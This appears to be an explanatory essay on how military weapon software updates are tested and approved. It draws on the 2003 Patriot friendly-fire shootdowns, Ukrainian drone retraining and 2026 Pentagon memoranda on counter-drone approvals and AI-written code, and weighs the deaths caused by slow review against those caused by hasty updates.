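The rules and the software suited a war with many enemy missiles. In this war, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would concern friendly aircraft.

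Commanders wanted a second look before each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for much of the previous 35 years, describes what they did. Crews kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. About ten days after the Tornado was lost, radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. The missile found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

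The new procedure turned a routine order into a firing decision, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. It had looked like a tightening change because it added a step before every shot. Nobody had edited the software, so a rule that required tests only after software updates would not have applied. Change C, which requires a person to approve each target, carries a similar risk. If operators are used to pressing a button to acknowledge a message, and the same button now approves a strike, some will approve strikes by accident.

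After the second loss, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, had argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews who could not tell missiles from aircraft needed much more restrictive rules. Under the Air Force's order, Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, and in Hawley's view the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. There were no more missiles to shoot at, which was lucky for the coalition.

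### The software repair

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists the remedies that followed the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003: satellite radio to connect battalions with higher headquarters, better software for classifying and matching radar tracks, and revised tactics. The main software update was called Post-Deployment Build 6. Hawley, who took part in its operational test about three years after the shootdowns, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that similar errors were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the update demanded more of operators than their training provided. The request to release the update mostly did not address these problems.

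| Remedy | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby | Procedure, within days | Crews shot down the F/A-18 when a launcher returned to ready |
| Air Force permission for each shot | Procedure, after the second loss | No more friendly losses, but little protection against fast missiles |
| Post-Deployment Build 6 | Software, tested about three years later | Friendly-fire errors recurred in the test |
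| Training on confusing cases | Training | Still too short in 2017, in Hawley's judgement |

Operational tests before the war had also shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix this and trainers did not tell the operators. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had permanently fixed the poor identification of friendly aircraft, a problem familiar from exercises. Independent tests that find a dangerous fault protect nobody if officials field the weapon anyway. The board separately called for changes in training, displays and software, so the case for better training does not rest only on Hawley, who specialises in human performance and might be expected to stress it.

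### Ukraine: updates driven by the enemy

Ukraine's forces update their drones far more often than the US Army updated the Patriot, because Russian jamming and camouflage keep changing. In many attack drones with autonomous functions, an operator picks a target on a screen and the software follows it for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar found that Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy adapts.

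Ukraine's Ministry of Defence approves a drone model for supply to the armed forces through a procedure it calls codification. Manufacturers and front-line workshops also alter drones after delivery. It is much less clear who approves a new version of the targeting software, or whether anyone has to. Article 36 binds Ukraine as a party to Additional Protocol I, but Ukraine has published little about how its lawyers treat a retrained targeting model, including whether a legal adviser reviews each update.

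The Ukrainian experience therefore shows that an army can update its drones quickly, but not how safe the updates are. Manufacturers quote high hit rates, which help sell drones but do not count civilian vehicles that the software mistook for tanks. Failed updates rarely become public. The evidence also applies only partly to the loitering munition, because an operator picks each target for these drones, while the munition would have to select its own. A bad update might make one of these drones lose its target or drift on to something nearby, but the drone would not normally select a target on its own.

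### The American counter-drone memorandum

The memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 treats slow approval as a danger in its own right. It covers only weapons and sensors used against drones, so it would not apply to the loitering munition, and it leaves the rules for using these systems in operations unchanged. As well as ending repeated safety reviews where no material change has created a new risk, it sets several rules for approving officials, according to ExecutiveGov:

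- Lawyers should complete a weapon's legal review within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401.
- A unit that gets no answer within 30 days must inform the defence secretary's office.

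The ten days begin only when the lawyers have the information they need. Engineers who send a comparison of the old and new versions with the first request could get an answer much sooner than those who send a brochure. Soldiers may want an update like the one for tanks covered in tyres within hours, so even ten days is a long wait. An interim approval could let them use the update in the meantime if it specified one version, one place and an end date.

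The duty to reuse other services' approvals saves work, but an approval may not suit every place where the weapon is used. In the Tornado case, a description of enemy missiles broad enough for the whole world was wrong for Kuwait. Similarly, a counter-drone gun that one service has cleared for a desert base may be a poor choice beside a busy airport, even if the gun and the enemy drone are the same. The memorandum addresses this problem by treating the use case as one of the things another office must have cleared.

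Vincent reports that the corrected copy, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It also removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal support and help with fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of JIATF-401. This change may be only administrative, but the task force exists to get counter-drone weapons into use, and its legal adviser will handle reviews that might prevent that.

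Under these rules, an official who refuses approval has to write more than before. Neither press account mentions a similar record of harm that follows an approval. A cautious official will soon have a longer record of delays than a careless one, whose file may stay empty until something goes wrong.

### The software instruction

A broader Pentagon instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software*, took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and remain accountable for it. According to MeriTalk, the same review applies to AI-written automated tests. This is sensible, because a model could make the same error in a rule layer and in its test, and the faulty layer could then pass.

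Each part of the department must set risk requirements for its own AI systems, check that performance is good enough before deployment, and keep monitoring it during use. Development teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. After a failure, these records would help engineers find out whether other weapons have the same fault.

ExecutiveGov reports that the instruction also links operational evaluation to the automated pipeline that developers use to build, test and release software. Each new version could then go through many checks within hours. These checks could not show how soldiers would use the new version under fire, and the Patriot's software repair failed its test on that point.

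### A new command and a smaller test office

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a team to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the project's leaders expect the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has.

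Agincourt is also to test a way of buying weapons that connects operators, developers and manufacturers. This could prevent some accidents. Ding blames several, including the Patriot's in 2003, on a system in which soldiers saw the software only when it was almost finished. He also finds that frequent updates based on users' experience reduced risk in the 2021 Kabul airlift. That software helped people plan and command operations and did not select targets, so the finding may not apply to weapons.

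But the same reform could let the people who want a weapon also test it. The National Law Review, a legal publication, names one task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over operational tests. The command's testers would know the weapons and the enemy well, but their commander might be waiting for the update they were testing.

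Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone independent of the armed services would judge whether weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the cuts would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called them reckless.

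Under Directive 3000.09, the director still decides how much testing a changed autonomous weapon needs. With the same workload, each person in the office now has about twice as much to do. No public investigation appears to have tied any weapon failure to the cuts. Such a link would be hard to find, because the most likely effect is that testers miss some faults, and people may blame other causes when those faults appear.

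### Britain and Australia

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive. They cover an AI system throughout its life, so the people responsible for it keep their duties after it enters service. Each defence organisation must also name a senior officer responsible for AI. These rules and the ministry's 2016 promise to repeat a legal review after any change in use or capability are together stricter on paper than the American rule for counter-drone weapons, which starts by setting out what officials may not repeat. Australia has made a similar commitment to follow an autonomous weapon throughout its service. However, these written duties do not show how often Britain or Australia has examined an update, or whether either has ever stopped one.

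### Does delay or haste kill more people?

Supporters of faster approval argue that a missing update is as dangerous as a bad one. A base that waits 60 days for permission to use a jammer is exposed to drones throughout, and no reviewer takes the blame if one gets through. Supporters also argue that repeating a safety review of an unchanged system adds almost nothing. They can also point out that the Patriot still had faults after years of testing and review.

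Critics worry that officials will drop checks when they are short of time. The standby procedure of 2003 was a quick response to a real danger, and it contributed to a death. A tester may find it hard to report that an update has failed if they depend on the commander who requested it.

Both sides could be right about different updates, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a review takes ten days and the update would prevent 0.02 deaths a day. The delay then results in 0.2 deaths on average. Suppose also that the review finds a fault in one update in 50, and that each fault would have killed ten people. The review then prevents an average of 0.2 deaths per update, the same number that the delay causes. A five-day review would save another 0.1 lives per update if it still caught every fault. If it caught only half of them, that gain would disappear.

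Nobody outside the armed forces can put real numbers into this calculation. For each update, the armed forces would need to record:

- when they discovered the problem, finished the correction, received each approval, and delivered and installed the new version;
- the attacks during each wait that the update would probably have stopped;
- the faults that each reviewer found, and whether engineers corrected them before release;
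- the failures after ordinary, interim and reused approvals, with the number of times soldiers used each version.

The "risk of inaction" reports could supply part of this record, but only for requests that officials delayed or refused. The dates matter because they show where the delay occurred. A faster legal review would not have helped at Dhahran, where the software spent its last ten days in transit.

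Comparing fast and slow approvals directly would mislead, because officials will probably use the fast route for the easiest updates and the most urgent ones. A fairer test would continue the full review after an interim approval and count the serious faults the quick check missed. If reviewers found almost none in several hundred updates, they could safely drop much of the full review. Someone outside the chain of command would have to count the faults. GAO's auditors provided that kind of outside check after Dhahran, when they interviewed the project's officials and repeated the key timing calculations.
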